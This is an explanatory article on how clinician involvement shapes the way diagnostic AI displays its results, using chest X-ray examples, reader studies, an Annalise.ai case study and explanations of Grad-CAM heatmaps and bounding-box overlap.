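# How Clinicians Shape What Medical AI Shows

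## What a diagnostic AI shows and who decides it

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a patient's data, most often a medical image, and gives a clinician a result to use in making a diagnosis. Radiology departments use it to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. The clinician doesn't see the calculation, only a result shown as a word, a number, a coloured patch on the image or a paragraph of text. In clinician-in-the-loop design, practising clinicians help choose what the AI shows. This differs from checking a finished system's results, which radiologists can do even if no radiologist helped design the screen.

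### One X-ray, several displays

A man arrives at an emergency department short of breath and has a chest X-ray. He has a small pneumothorax, an easily missed pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. An AI model analyses the image and gives each disease on its list a score between 0 and 1. The score for pneumothorax is 0.82.

The simplest result a diagnostic AI can show is the word "abnormal", which might only move the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. In the United States, triage software is limited to this kind of output. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Product Classification* describes this software as giving no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. The regulation behind it, which FindLaw reproduces, adds that the device does not mark or highlight a specific location. Software that does mark the image is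 computer-assisted detection, which FDA guidance treats separately. A new example is the chest X-ray tool in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). So a radiologist who asks the maker of a triage tool to add a box on the image is asking for a different type of product.

A confidence score looks more informative, but it can be defined in more than one way. The obvious score to show for our patient is "82%". The interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), an experiment with joint X-rays, instead showed the distance from the decision threshold, calculated as |2p − 1|, where p is the model's output. On that scale, 0.82 becomes 64% and 0.5 becomes 0%. An output of 0.18 also becomes 64%, but with the label "no pneumothorax".

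The difference matters because doctors act on the number. In *Multimodal Healthcare AI* (Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist said that a doubtful finding with a confidence of about 56% would be dropped. On the |2p − 1| scale, 56% corresponds to a model output of 0.78. IHE (2022), which writes technical specifications for hospital systems, noted that physicians often ask for confidence, that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that some users take the number more literally than they should. Even a wrong diagnosis can have a high score, as in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where one appeared with 99.3% confidence.

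Other displays mark areas of the image. A heatmap is a coloured layer showing which areas most influenced the AI's result, so it gives information about the model rather than the patient. Software usually works out these areas backwards from the model's internal calculations. A bounding box is a rectangle around the area where the AI reports a finding in the patient. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes some pneumothorax models that learned to detect the treatment instead of the disease. If our patient already had a chest drain, a heatmap from such a model might highlight the drain. That would be useful to know, but a box at the top of the lung would hide it.

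The AI could also draft a written report: "Small right apical pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, the radiologists' own reports had a median length of 5 words, while the medians for five AI systems ranged from 10 to 275. Radiologists in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) said that with only a label, they still had to go back to the image to locate and describe the finding, whereas written reasoning with a pre-filled report saved them substantial time. Regulators are only beginning to deal with this format. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a status that speeds up review but does not give permission to sell.

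Finally, the AI could list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with pneumothorax first, followed by a bulla, an air-filled space inside the lung that doctors often confuse with pneumothorax.

Any of these can come with metadata, the information shown beside the finding, such as confidence, image quality, intended use, model version and the patients the model was trained on. For our man, it might be "patient lying down, low image quality; for adults only; version 2.1". Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, reviewed 43 papers and counted 15 kinds of information that such interfaces present. They use "metadata" more narrowly, for facts about the task, dataset and model, and treat class confidence as part of the AI's output. IHE's specification requires a compliant display to make the algorithm's name, version and manufacturer available,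 along with the date and time of the result, though these details may be two clicks away.

### Where clinicians come in

Long before anyone designs a screen, a development team chooses which diseases the model will cover, collects images and finds people to label them. The team then trains the model and sets a threshold, the value above which the software reports a finding. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would report no finding for our patient's 0.82. According to IHE, regulatory approval may freeze that threshold, but a hospital may still set a second one for what appears on its own screens. A clinician's influence therefore depends a great deal on when they join the process.

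Clinicians embedded in the development team can take part from the start. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes a team of ten, five with computing expertise and five behavioural-health professionals and trainees. They met weekly and either piloted design decisions or voted on them. In the project that Yildirim and colleagues describe, radiologists on the team rejected an early proposal to show a list of AI findings from which the radiologist would still dictate the report. They said it had little value because it would save no time.

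Embedding clinicians in a development team gives them a chance to shape the AI but doesn't guarantee that they will. Yildirim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without an AI background helped with the interface but rarely joined conversations about what the model should predict.

Interviews reach more people and take less of each person's time. In repeated rounds, developers show a version, revise it and come back. This can change the wording, the layout and which of the model's outputs appear first, but it cannot add an output the model does not produce. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* put the heatmap and the confidence level first, but some also wanted the AI to distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. If the training data is labeled only "nodule", meeting that request requires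 new labels and a new model.

In co-design, clinicians help design the tool, for instance by sketching or criticising prototypes. For *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google's researchers began each session with an interview about how the clinician reasons and followed it with a design activity. Co-design is limited because prototypes often have no working AI behind them, so participants don't see the mistakes it would make. Yildirim and colleagues, who showed mock-ups to 13 outside clinicians, say that such feedback is speculative.

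Those 13 came from eight hospitals in two countries, but each gave only one hour. A clinical network offers similar breadth on an ongoing basis. Its members are clinicians or clinics at several sites, often in several countries, who advise on a system, test it or use it. A network can reveal that a display works in one hospital but fails in another. However, it usually only advises the developer, who decides what the system shows.

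Senior reviewers have a different kind of power, because they decide which findings are right. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), three expert radiologists judged the AI's findings in 160 examples, and their majority vote determined whether its advice counted as correct. In routine work, senior doctors play a similar role when they check and sign a junior's report, as at the hospital in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. These reviewers may have no direct say in what the screen shows, but they shape its results when they label training images.

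### Counting mistakes

To find out what a display does to decisions, researchers mostly run reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret the same set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays, of which 20 show a pneumothorax, first alone and then with AI. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Disease present (20) | Disease absent (80) |
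|---|---|---|
| Alone: reports pneumothorax | 14 | 8 false positives |
| Alone: reports none | 6 false negatives | 72 |
| With AI: reports pneumothorax | 17 | 12 false positives |
| With AI: reports none | 3 false negatives | 68 |

A false negative is a disease that is present but missed, and a false positive is one reported but absent. With the AI, sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the reader catches, rises from 70% to 85%. Specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader correctly clears, falls from 90% to 85%. The number of correct answers falls from 86 to 85 out of 100, so by that count the AI did not help.

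The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) gives the opposite result. It is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, here 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs, in which the reader rates the diseased case as more suspicious, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a reader who answers only yes or no, AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it rises here from 0.80 to 0.85. Unlike plain accuracy, AUC gives the 20 sick patients as a group as much weight as the 80 healthy ones.

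The mix of cases also matters. Researchers often use test sets with a higher share of diseased patients than clinics see, as in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, where six intensive-care doctors read X-rays before and after seeing AI heatmaps. In the invented example, three extra detections came with four extra false alarms. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had the disease, and the reader behaved the same way, those three detections would come with 49 extra false alarms.

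None of these totals shows what happens when the AI is wrong. Suppose it was right on 80 of the 100 cases and wrong on 20. Working alone, the reader might get 71 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 right. With AI, the same reader might get 77 and 8. The total drops only from 86 to 85, but the reader gets seven fewer cases right where the AI is wrong. Accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

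In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images and randomly assigned them to no AI or to one of three forms of advice from GPT-4: a list of five diagnoses, a single diagnosis, or step-by-step reasoning. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that answer 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. When a single diagnosis was wrong, they gave it 25% of the time with a correct explanation and 31% with an incorrect one. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis always came with a wrong explanation, and radiologists gave that diagnosis 30% of the time.

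This result is surprising, because a list of alternatives seems like the cautious option, and I would not rely on it too heavily. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. The three prompts also produced errors on different cases, so the effect of the display is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case. The same problem affects the main finding. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, but that version of the advice was also right more often. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

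### From involvement to patients

The case for clinician-in-the-loop design has three steps. Involving clinicians changes the display, the display changes decisions, and the decisions change what happens to patients. Each step needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any step does. Whether a display makes use safer is therefore a separate question from whether involving clinicians leads to safer displays. Safe use here means following the AI when it is right, overruling it when it is wrong, and causing patients no added harm.

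The middle step, how the AI's findings are displayed, is the easiest to test cleanly. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) kept the AI the same and varied only the display. Five trainee radiologists read 249 emergency chest X-rays three times, at least a month apart, with an outline and a number, a heatmap, or both. Sensitivity was 68.2% with the outline, 70.3% with the heatmap and 71.5% with both, while specificity stayed at about 89%. On average, each reader caught roughly five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays with the best display than with the worst. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, so the trainees rejected many correct detections with every display. Such under-reliance is also a failure. The study had five readers from one hospital and no session without AI, so it supports only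 a modest claim, that the display alone can shift decisions a little.

It is much less clear whether clinicians would pick the display that helps them. In Hong and colleagues' survey, three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, which was also the most accurate but scored highest for visual fatigue. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate eight ways of explaining a chest X-ray diagnosis. A bounding box with a written report scored highest on every criterion, with 4.18 out of 5 for understandability. Its high ratings did not protect participants from bad advice, as those using it gave false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones another 20%. These percentages are weak evidence about any particular design, because half of the AI diagnoses in the survey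 were deliberately wrong and each display had only one wrong case.

The last step, whether a diagnosis helps the patient, is the hardest to observe. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes treatment, and a small pneumothorax may need only monitoring. Even trials in working clinics tend not to measure this step. The protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* compares physicians with and without AI support, and its primary outcome is whether the physician correctly identifies at least one of five findings, judged against a thoracic radiologist's reading.

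## Chest X-ray software revised after interviews with radiologists

Annalise.ai, a Sydney company founded in 2019 that now trades as Harrison.ai, sells software that checks a chest X-ray for 124 findings, from pneumothorax and rib fractures to misplaced feeding tubes. Its designers decided how to display those findings partly by showing prototypes to radiologists and asking what they thought. Radiologists at a Melbourne hospital later measured how well their colleagues read X-rays with different versions of the display. Most of the readers preferred the fullest version, but only the simplest one clearly helped them read the X-rays.

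### Rounds of four to seven radiologists

Tang, Seah and colleagues, all Annalise employees, described the design process in a poster for the 2021 European Congress of Radiology. In each round, four to seven radiologists tried a prototype during a structured interview. The interviews covered the names and grouping of the 124 findings, the radiologists' attitudes to the confidence bar and the highlighted regions, and how the AI window behaved alongside their other software. The designers then revised the prototype and began another round. The poster includes quotes from radiologists from Australia and the United States, and from one Australian emergency doctor.

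An American interventional radiologist, a specialist who treats patients under image guidance, described switching between the patient list, the dictation software and a web browser, and complained that "everything's just opening on top of each other". In the version that hospitals received, the AI window opens automatically at the right of the screen when the radiologist loads a chest X-ray and shrinks away after a period without use, according to the company's *Annalise CXR Viewer User Training Materials*.

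The software lists findings in order of clinical severity, as ranked by Annalise's own expert radiologists, according to the *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024). A hospital can change the order and grouping of the findings.

### What came out of the interviews

The confidence bar went through several revisions. The later version shows the model's score relative to the threshold for a positive call, with a range of uncertainty around the score. It includes the threshold because each of the 124 findings has its own. With hypothetical thresholds of 0.3 for pneumothorax and 0.6 for a lung nodule, a score of 0.5 would be clearly positive for pneumothorax and negative for the nodule, so showing only "50%" would mislead the reader about both.

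Clinicians liked the bar because it showed the AI's uncertainty. One Australian radiologist pointed out that three radiologists can give three opinions on the same X-ray. The emergency doctor liked seeing that the AI was unsure, because that left room to disagree with it. The designers similarly argued that radiologists write "probable" in their reports, while most AI tools reduce every score to present or absent. The poster includes two X-rays on which the software reported a pneumothorax. One score was well above the threshold, and the other was borderline. The patient with the borderline score had no pneumothorax. The bar is meant for cases like this, though two hand-picked X-rays can't show how often borderline results are wrong.

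The region map is a purple overlay on the part of the image where the software reports a finding. One interventional radiologist thought it showed an area of concern better than words would. The designers also had in mind a well-known failure in which rulers and surgeons' skin markings in photographs swayed an AI meant to recognise melanoma. The map lets the user check whether the software has picked out a sensible place, without searching the whole image for whatever set it off. In the poster's example, the software reported a fresh rib fracture, but the map marked a rib that had broken long before. Jones, Danaher and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model*, found that radiologists using the software in ordinary work rejected 15 of the 54 acute rib fractures it reported.

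Annalise's map differs from a usual heatmap because the region is itself a prediction. The poster describes a "Y-net", a network in which one branch scores the findings and another draws the region. The designers argue that both outputs therefore reflect the same understanding of the image, but nothing forces the score to depend on the pixels inside the region. If the score were based on a chest drain, the other branch could still outline the pocket of air correctly, and the map would reassure the user about a score based on the wrong part of the image.

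The third feature lets the software attach several findings to one abnormality. A pale patch on the lung might be labelled "focal airspace opacity", "segmental collapse" and "pulmonary mass", each with its own confidence. An Australian radiologist said that a human would probably think of only the top two or three possibilities, but might find the fifth on the AI's list reasonable. The designers' reason was that the model has no access to the patient's history or earlier scans, so the choice should stay with someone who does. The idea is sensible, but it depends on radiologists treating the list as a set of options. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists often accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list. That result is only a warning here, because the experiment used lists of diagnoses for a whole case, not several labels for one patch.

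### The display goes into a reader study

The interviews collected only opinions, but *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces* (Tang, Lai and colleagues, 2023) measured performance. The first author, Jennifer Tang of the Royal Melbourne Hospital, is not the Tang of the company's poster. The study used Annalise's commercial chest X-ray model in a demonstration interface that the researchers had customised. All the authors worked at the hospital and declared no funding for the study. Harrison.ai's web page on Jennifer Tang's 2023 conference poster confirms the product, though it swaps the numbers of diseased and healthy cases.

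Ten radiologists, eight fully qualified and two in training, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays. A nodule is a small rounded spot that can be an early cancer, and a mass is a larger one. Tissue samples had confirmed a nodule or mass in 81 patients, and CT scans had shown normal lungs in the other 59. The radiologists had 25 seconds per case and read with no AI or with one of three AI displays: text only, text with a confidence score, or text with the score and an image overlay. The readings were four weeks apart to let the radiologists forget the cases. The score and overlay appeared only when the AI reported a nodule or mass, so an X-ray that the AI cleared looked much the same under all three displays.

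| Display | AUC | Change from no AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | |
| Text only | 0.87 | +0.05 | below 0.001 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.46 |
| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.66 |

Eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with text, score and overlay. Pairing each of the 81 diseased cases with each of the 59 healthy ones gives 4,779 pairs, and with text alone an average reader put about 240 more of them in the right order.

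The score lowered AUC by 0.05 and text alone raised it by the same amount, but only the rise was statistically significant. With an ordinary normal approximation, the P value of 0.46 for the score implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.07, while the P value below 0.001 for text alone implies one of 0.015 at most. So the results with the score were several times noisier, perhaps because it helped some readers and hurt others. The same calculation for the favourite display gives a plausible range from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.07, though this is rough because the published figures are rounded.

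Tang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that there was "no difference in performance" between the fuller displays and no AI. Their data are consistent with a fair amount of harm, and also with a benefit as large as the one from text. The significance tests they report compare each display with no AI, not with the other displays. The study provides firm evidence that plain text helped, while its best estimate is that the favourite display did not. A hospital that had to choose on this evidence alone should choose the text.

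### Why the plainer display might win

The 25-second time limit may have made the overlay less useful, because the overlay and score gave readers two more things to check. The Radiological Society of North America's summary of the study lists the limit among its weaknesses for this reason. More generally, Tejani, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in the primer *AI for Radiology*, discuss the mental burden that a poor interface adds. A radiologist who could spend a minute on a difficult film might get more out of the overlay than these readers did.

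The score may also have led readers to reject correct findings. According to Annalise's training slides, the company deliberately sets low thresholds for some critical findings, including nodules, so that the software misses fewer of them but raises more false alarms. If the study used similar settings, some real nodules scored only just above the threshold. Text alone presents such a nodule as positive, while a score shows it as doubtful, the kind of finding that a radiologist in Yildirim and colleagues' project would drop. The doubt that the emergency doctor welcomed in the interview would then lead readers to reject cancers as well as false alarms. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the published averages can't separate it from the effect of the time limit.

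Preference and performance don't always diverge. In the study by Hong and colleagues, trainees were most accurate with the display they liked best. Sometimes, explaining the software's output makes little difference. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, 20 radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT with an interface that designers had refined through feedback from radiologists. Their assessments did not differ significantly between a version that explained its output and one that did not.

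The Melbourne result is also narrow, since it comes from ten readers at one centre using one product for one task, and the software covers another 120 or so findings. An overlay may help less with nodules than with rib fractures, where much of the work is finding the right rib. Well over half of the test patients had a nodule or mass, a far higher share than a radiologist would see in a normal week. IxDA's *Annalise Enterprise* (2023), a design award entry with the company's own description, reports a contrary result from a larger reader study, in which the software improved radiologists' accuracy by 45%, averaged across all findings. But that study compared AI with no AI, so it can't show which parts of the display improved accuracy.

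### What an interview can and cannot find out

Radiologists can tell whether a window covers the dictation software, whether a finding has the name their colleagues use, and whether a list is in a sensible order. Four to seven people are enough to expose many problems of this kind, which can be fixed without calculating an AUC. Radiologists are much less able to judge whether a coloured patch makes them more accurate, because they seldom learn which of their readings were wrong, and an interview about a prototype gives them no correct answers to check against. Annalise asked about "attitudes" in its rounds of interviews, which could measure those but not accuracy.

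Radiologists' sense that software makes them more accurate isn't good evidence that it does. Jones and colleagues had 11 radiologists use the Annalise software in their normal work for about six weeks, on 2,972 cases. After the radiologist's first read, the software displayed its findings list, a confidence indicator and the region overlay. The radiologists reported that the AI led them to significantly change 92 reports and the management of 43 patients. The software flagged two lung lesions that they had missed and that turned out to be cancer. Three radiologists, each within four years of finishing training, accounted for more than half of the changed reports.

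In the survey afterwards, nine out of ten said their accuracy had improved. They may have been right, but the study had no reference standard to check them against. If a radiologist copied a false alarm into a report, it would have counted as a significant change, just as a real cancer did. Annalise supplied the software for free and paid for a statistician, and several of the authors worked for the company.

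EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a reader study in which radiologists with AI support read faster and with more confidence, but were no more accurate overall. For nodules and pleural effusions (fluid around the lung), several pairings of radiologist and AI system did worse than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives.

Small groups can also give a misleading picture of how well a tool will satisfy its users over time. Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a different company's chest CT software at a large public hospital in Brisbane. Four radiologists, about as many as in a small Annalise round, tried it in 2021 and reported good experiences. The researchers then conducted 43 interviews with staff before, during and after the full rollout.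 Information overload and inconsistent accuracy became prominent complaints once the software was in use. The researchers counted 56 barriers before the rollout and 82 a year after it. Enablers also rose, from 18 to 33, and the later phase had slightly more interviews, so the counts are only a loose guide.

Preferences also vary by specialty. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians outside radiology preferred a colour heatmap, while 69% of radiologists preferred greyscale. A company that interviews mostly radiologists will therefore tend to build a display that suits radiologists, even if emergency doctors end up using it at night.

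The eight radiologists may reasonably value the overlay for letting them check the AI's claim or explain it to a colleague, neither of which AUC measures. But their preference isn't evidence that the overlay makes the AI safer to use. Jennifer Tang, in Royal Melbourne Hospital's *Artificial intelligence changes the way radiologists read scans*, warned against designing interfaces "simply based on user preference". Designers could use interviews to generate candidate displays and a reader study to choose among them. The study need not add much time. At 25 seconds a case, one pass through the Melbourne test set takes 58 minutes, about as long as an interview.

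### The display since 2021

Harrison.ai lists the Melbourne study as evidence on its website, including Tang and colleagues' conclusion that preference did not match performance, but it has kept the score and the overlay. In the 2024 user guide, the radiologist first sees a written list of findings, and pointing at one brings up the image with the purple overlay and the confidence bar. The award entry calls this progressive disclosure and adds that the list can start collapsed, to reduce the risk of biasing the reader. The display therefore ranges from something close to text-only, if the radiologist reads only the list, to the full version, if they point at every finding. This staged display may well be better than any of those in the Melbourne study, which did not test it.

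Users can hide the overlay, though it comes back when they hover over a finding's location icon. The personal settings described in the guide include a greyscale mode but no switch for the confidence bar. For some findings the software draws no region, because the company considers the location "obvious to the clinician". Others get only an arrow to the left or right side. Hospitals can turn on a feedback mode that lets radiologists reject a finding, add a missing one or mark a region as wrong.

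The uncertainty range on the bar is the least convincing part. The company's undated essay *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI* explains the purpose of such a range. Many AI systems combine the votes of several models. If the models agree on a low score, the range is narrow and the case itself is ambiguous. If they disagree, the range is wide, and the system may not have seen enough similar cases. Distinguishing hard images from unfamiliar ones would be useful to a radiologist.

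The user guide, however, describes the 95% confidence interval on the bar as a fixed number that the software adds to and subtracts from the score, so the interval can't widen for an unfamiliar patient. It extends below the threshold whenever the score is within a set distance of it, so it only adds a cutoff for which scores count as close. The guide also says the interval indicates the probability of a false positive, which an interval of that kind doesn't do. If the guide is accurate, a radiologist who had read the essay would misinterpret the bar.

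Each hospital sets its own threshold with the company's help before first use and can ask for changes later. The same X-ray with the same score can therefore be a clear positive in one hospital, borderline in a second and missing from the list in a third. *Introduction to CXR* (2026), an online guide dated July, shows the threshold as a vertical white line on the confidence scale, and the company describes the bar as giving the AI's output "a human element".

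Most of the other figures the company has published about the display concern use and satisfaction, the same kind of thing the interviews asked about. *User Interface Design recognised as 'Best in Class'*, which announces another design award, reports hundreds of hours of observing, interviewing and testing with hundreds of radiologists. It also reports that 93% of users still use the software intensively after two months and that 90% think it has a positive effect on their reporting.

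Harrison.ai's next step is a model that drafts the whole radiology report. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* says such a system should ideally also provide calibrated confidence and interpretable evidence for its conclusions. If the model's confidence is calibrated, about 80% of the findings it gives 80% confidence are real. The chest X-ray bar instead shows how far a score lies from a threshold that each hospital can move. A radiologist can see from the bar that a call was close, but not how often equally close calls are right.

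## From heatmaps to bounding boxes

Annalise trained its software to predict a region for each finding. Most heatmaps are instead by-products of models trained only to name diseases. Many doctors find these heatmaps hard to use, and researchers have found that they often point to the wrong place. Some design teams have therefore tried plainer marks, such as rectangles, circles or outlines. Doctors tend to find these easier to understand, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy, and some evidence favours heatmaps.

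### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) described the method behind many of these heatmaps. The method works on convolutional neural networks, which run an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. In two of the networks they used, the last of these layers produced grids of 14 by 14 cells. On a chest film 35 cm wide and 43 cm high, one cell would cover about 2.5 by 3 cm.

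Suppose the man with the pneumothorax now has a chest drain, and the software has to produce a heatmap for his pneumothorax score. It first calculates how much the score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. The software then averages the gradients over all the cells of a map, which gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

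Here $y^c$ is the score for disease $c$ before the model converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and $A_{ij}^k$ is the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. $Z$ is the number of cells, which is 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. A positive weight means more of this pattern would raise the pneumothorax score.

Next, the software multiplies every map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero, a step that engineers call ReLU:

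$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative totals because those cells are probably evidence for another category. Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

A real network has hundreds of feature maps, but this invented example uses two. Map A responds to thin bright lines and has a weight of 0.6. Map B responds to rib edges and has a weight of −0.2.

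| Part of the X-ray | Map A | Map B | Weighted sum | Heatmap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the right lung | 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Chest drain | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower rib | 0 | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |

The drain lights up because it is a thin bright line, like the edge of the collapsed lung. Averaging also loses information because it gives each map one weight for the whole image. A cell can therefore light up because the pattern is there, even if changing that cell would hardly change the score.

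The coarse grid limits what a heatmap can explain. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this with photographs, where the heatmap covered the cat but didn't show why the network had called it a tiger cat. They combined the heatmap with a pixel-by-pixel method to make a sharper version that picks out the stripes. Radiologists have the same problem, because a heatmap may cover a lump without showing which feature of it looked malignant.

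### Two ways to get a box

To turn a heatmap into a rectangle, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected patch. In the invented example, the cutoff is 15% of 2.8, or 0.42, which keeps both the top of the lung and the drain. If their cells touch, the box encloses both. A cutoff of 40%, or 1.12, excludes the drain and shrinks the box, although the model and the X-ray are the same. Because the cutoff is a percentage of the map's own maximum, the method produces a box for any disease on the list, including diseases the patient doesn't have, unless every cell is zero.

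Clinicians draw rectangles around the findings on thousands of training images, and a detection model learns from these to output four coordinates, a label and a score for each finding. During training, a box in the wrong place counts as an error, whereas a model trained only to name diseases gets no feedback on location.

Drawing the training examples takes experts a lot of time. *High-fidelity detection, subtyping, and localization of five skin neoplasms* (Requa, Godard and colleagues, 2022) describes software from the American company PathologyWatch for detecting skin cancer on digitised microscope slides. Its training set included 106,692 hand-drawn annotations on 2,188 slides, about 49 per slide, and at least two skin pathologists had to agree on each annotation. In early experiments, the developers could not locate lesions reliably without such drawings. Heatmaps don't require them,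 which is much of their appeal to developers.

Bounding boxes that look alike on a screen can mean different things. In *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, a study of bone and joint X-rays, the boxes come from Grad-CAM. The researchers had no expert drawings to check them against, and they warn that the boxes are approximate regions, not validated locations of disease. Newer report-writing models use another kind of box. For *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), developers instructed a language model to insert box coordinates into written reasoning, just before the sentence about each region. Those boxes mark the body part under discussion, which may be much larger than the disease.

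### Measuring the overlap

When expert drawings do exist, researchers usually compare the expert's region with the software's by intersection over union (IoU), the area both cover divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a radiologist draws a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high around the pocket of air. The software draws one 120 wide and 80 high, starting 20 pixels further right and 10 further down. The shared area is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. The boxes have areas of 6,000 and 9,600, so together they cover 6,000 + 9,600 − 4,000 = 11,600 pixels. The IoU is 4,000 ÷ 11,600, or about 0.34, on a scale where identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

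The software's box covers two-thirds of the true region, which may be enough to direct a radiologist's eye, but it still gets a low score. The same error in position lowers the score more for small findings. If the software draws a box of exactly the right size but 5 pixels too far right and 5 too far down, the IoU is 0.82 for a finding 100 pixels across and 0.14 for one 10 pixels across.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their boxes in a photograph-labelling contest that counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Their network gave the wrong label to 30.4% of the photographs, and either the label or the box was wrong for 56.5%. So when the label was right, the box was still wrong more than a third of the time.

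### Checking heatmaps against radiologists

The most thorough check of heatmaps on X-rays is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; revised journal version 2022). It tested seven heatmap methods on models trained to recognise ten conditions in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outline of each condition, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines as a human benchmark. The researchers cut off each heatmap at a threshold and measured how much the remaining area overlapped the reference outline. They also measured the hit rate, a more lenient test of whether the heatmap's hottest point fell inside that outline.

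Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but still did worse than the radiologists. Its average overlap was 26.6% lower than theirs in the first version of the paper and 24.0% lower in the published one. Its hit rate was 29.4% lower. For lung lesions, the category that includes nodules, the overlap was 76.2% lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray.

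A misplaced heatmap is hard to interpret. The model was excellent at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have relied on something else in the image, which a radiologist would want to know. Or it may have used the device, and Grad-CAM produced a misleading map. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to tell the two apart, and it is even harder for a radiologist with a queue of X-rays.

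The comparison isn't entirely even, because the radiologists knew which conditions were present before they drew anything, while the heatmaps depended on the model's own predictions. To compensate, the researchers counted only X-rays on which the model had detected the condition. The heatmaps were also better placed when the model was more confident, so doctors would get the worst maps in the doubtful cases where they most need help.

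Grad-CAM outperformed the radiologists on consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, with 56.1% higher overlap, and also on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Both often appear as large patches with vague edges, and radiologists may disagree about where such a patch ends. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the university's own account of the study, therefore overstated the findings when it reported that heatmaps "consistently underperformed".

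Later studies report better results for heatmaps, but on easier tests. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from X-rays that the model had classified correctly. They judged that 95 matched the expected abnormality at least partly, but 9 showed a visible response to artefacts in the image. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps had a high average IoU of 0.72 with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. The few lesions that the maps missed or barely marked were mostly under 3 mm across or faint.

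Even a well-placed heatmap may give the wrong impression. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on tuberculosis screening, shows X-rays with heatmaps made by two methods from the same model. The two methods usually marked similar areas but sometimes differed in how much of the lung they coloured and how intensely. A doctor who judged how sick a patient was by the coloured area could reach different conclusions from the two maps.

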